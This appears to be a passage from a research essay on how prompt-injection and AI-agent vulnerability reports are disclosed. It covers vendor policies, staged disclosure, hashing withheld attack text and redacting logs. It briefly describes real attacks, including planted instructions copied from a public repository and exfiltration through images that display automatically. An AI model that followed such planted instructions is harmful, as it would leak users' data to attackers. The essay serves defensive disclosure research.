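Many vendors have no disclosure rules for AI. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 36% had no channel for reporting a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Companies were also less consistent about accepting reports of prompt injection than of traditional problems such as unauthorized access to data. Bounty rules could therefore spread good habits among people who report to the largest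 companies, but someone who finds a flaw in a small company's agent may have no rules to follow.

### Detail that helps attackers

The strongest objection to fuller disclosure is that it can help attackers. The attacker who hijacked Cline's release process copied the planted text from Khan's public repository. A rule that every report must include a working attack would make such copying more common.

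The minimum list doesn't include the wording of the attack, and most of its items are of little use to an attacker. Knowing that a test had 20 attempts, or that its author works for a security company, doesn't help anyone steal data. But some items can help. Four of ROGUE-AI's rebuilt attacks worked because images were displayed automatically, and an attacker would want to know that. Someone writing a report sometimes has to choose between helping readers repeat the test and keeping a working method from attackers.

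Staged disclosure makes the choice easier by giving the vendor and the public different amounts of detail at different times. The researcher first sends the vendor everything, including the attack text and logs. They can then publish a report with the nine items and a description of the attack that omits its wording and any detail that would let a stranger rebuild it. The researcher publishes the rest once the vendor has fixed the problem or a deadline has passed. Hacktron handled Comet's earlier flaw in much this way.

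The nine dimensions are useful for describing an attack publicly. Chang and colleagues label the GitHub attack as a single visible, readable instruction that comes from an untrusted source, is on the same topic as the user's task, adds new actions, and still lets the task succeed. A developer can tell from these labels which defenses to check, and the labels include no attack text to copy.

The deadline is especially important for prompt injection. A vendor can close one way for data to get out, but no known fix completely stops models from following planted instructions, so a researcher who waited for one might never publish. An attack on one model may also work on others, so the deadline has to give their developers time to respond too. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Their system can send one report to several companies at once.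 A researcher who can't find a vendor's address can go to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which accepts reports about any company's systems.

An author who withholds the attack text can still publish its hash, a short code calculated from the text that doesn't reveal it. When the full text comes out, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the author hasn't changed the text. Preamble's claim to have found prompt injection first relies on its own documents. It would have had other evidence if it had published a hash of its report when it sent the report to OpenAI in May 2022.

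When disclosure is staged, a report should also include when and how the researcher contacted the vendor. SquareX and Perplexity still disagree about whether a private report arrived in readable form. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting forms and found that only two, CERT's and Google's, include a question about whether the problem is already public or soon will be. Yet the people who receive reports called this information critical for deciding what to handle first.

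### Hosted models that change

Companies run most leading models on their own servers and can change or withdraw them at any time, so recording a version that nobody will be able to use in a year may seem pointless.

Testers have good reason to record more when a model may change, because once the original version is gone, no one can repeat the experiment exactly, and the counts, the control and the log are the only evidence left. The date also helps explain conflicting results. If an attack worked in March and failed in June, a reader who knows both dates can check whether the model was updated in between. A reader without the dates may think one of the testers made a mistake.

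An author can't always give the exact version tested because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, companies often don't show users which version of a hosted product they are using. The author can still write "the version on the website on 3 March" and mention any settings the product displays. This won't make the test repeatable, but it will stop readers from assuming that the result applies to later versions with the same name.

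### Private data in logs

A full log would often be the most useful evidence, but it can contain other people's emails, customer records and passwords. A complete log of the SaaStr accident might have included details of more than a thousand executives. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that if companies had to publish detailed reports after every attack, a competitor could attack an agent just to force its owner to disclose confidential information.

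Experimenters can avoid most of this by testing on made-up data. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that researchers in OpenAI's program may attack only their own test accounts. If an inbox contains only made-up messages, its owner can publish the whole log after removing any working passwords.

People who report real accidents don't have that option. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend separating the evidence someone keeps from the part they publish, and giving an investigator or a court more detail than the public. The victim of an accident could save everything, publish the sequence of tool calls with names and contents removed, and let a trusted outsider compare the two. They should do this early. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a gradual attack may go unnoticed for longer.

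Removing private data from a log can also remove the cause of the agent's behavior. If the planted instruction was in a customer's email, deleting the email makes the rest of the log hard to understand. The author can replace the email with a description such as "an email from a stranger containing a request to forward files" and list the replacement among the details withheld.

### Paperwork that silences amateurs

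Goodside made prompt injection famous with a few short posts. If he had thought he needed a threat model, a control and a declaration of interests, he might not have bothered, and developers would have learned about the problem later. When Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, those who find flaws also warned that long forms would reduce the number of reports, but those who receive reports wanted more information.

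The FLARE-AI form deals with this by making few fields compulsory and allowing "unknown" where a question needs special knowledge. The minimum list should do the same. "One attempt, one success, no control, version unknown" honestly answers three of the items in eight words, and it helps readers more than a polished post that omits these details.

Goodside's posts would have satisfied the list reasonably well. They showed the model, the prompt and the result, and anyone with access to GPT-3 could repeat the test within minutes. When readers can easily repeat an experiment, the author needs to disclose less. The list matters most for experiments that are expensive, depend on a private setup, or involve a product the vendor has since changed.

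Some people also need to stay anonymous, because they are criticizing an employer or fear a lawsuit. Only three of the 12 forms that Longpre and colleagues compared allow this. A pseudonymous author can still disclose interests, for example by writing "I work for a company that sells a competing product". Readers can't verify such a statement, but they can't easily verify most other disclosures either.

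The list could do harm if forum moderators or companies used it to reject reports. A vendor that wanted to ignore an awkward finding could point to a missing version number. Readers should conclude less from a report that omits an item, but the omission shouldn't excuse a vendor from investigating the problem.

### Would such a list improve reports?

The evidence so far is indirect. Longpre and colleagues asked security researchers to use early versions of their form to report real flaws they had already found. The researchers identified confusing terms and missing options, which the team fixed. This made the form easier to use, but the team did not measure whether the form led to more or better reports, and left that to future work. Pustozerova and colleagues haven't tested their 17 elements on real incidents.

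Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that companies release fixes sooner when outsiders report ordinary software flaws. That is a good reason to tell vendors about flaws in agents, but it doesn't show that any particular list of disclosures makes reports more accurate. European aviation rules show that a duty to report can coexist with protection for those who report. They combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, remove identifying details, and avoid punishing honest mistakes. Unlike bloggers, however, pilots and airlines work under a regulator.

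The product details restored in ROGUE-AI's rebuilds are the most direct evidence for any single disclosure item. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the models had several tries at each revised version, and nobody checked whether the original authors would have supplied the detail if a disclosure list had included it.

Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could choose 40 attacks with complete records and write an ordinary blog post about each. They would give one set of testers only the posts and another set the same posts with the nine items added, then count how many attacks each set reproduced. Including a few attacks that never worked would also show whether the extra detail helps people recognize false reports or just makes every report more convincing. In a second experiment, researchers would need to ask amateurs to fill in the list to see how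 many give up.
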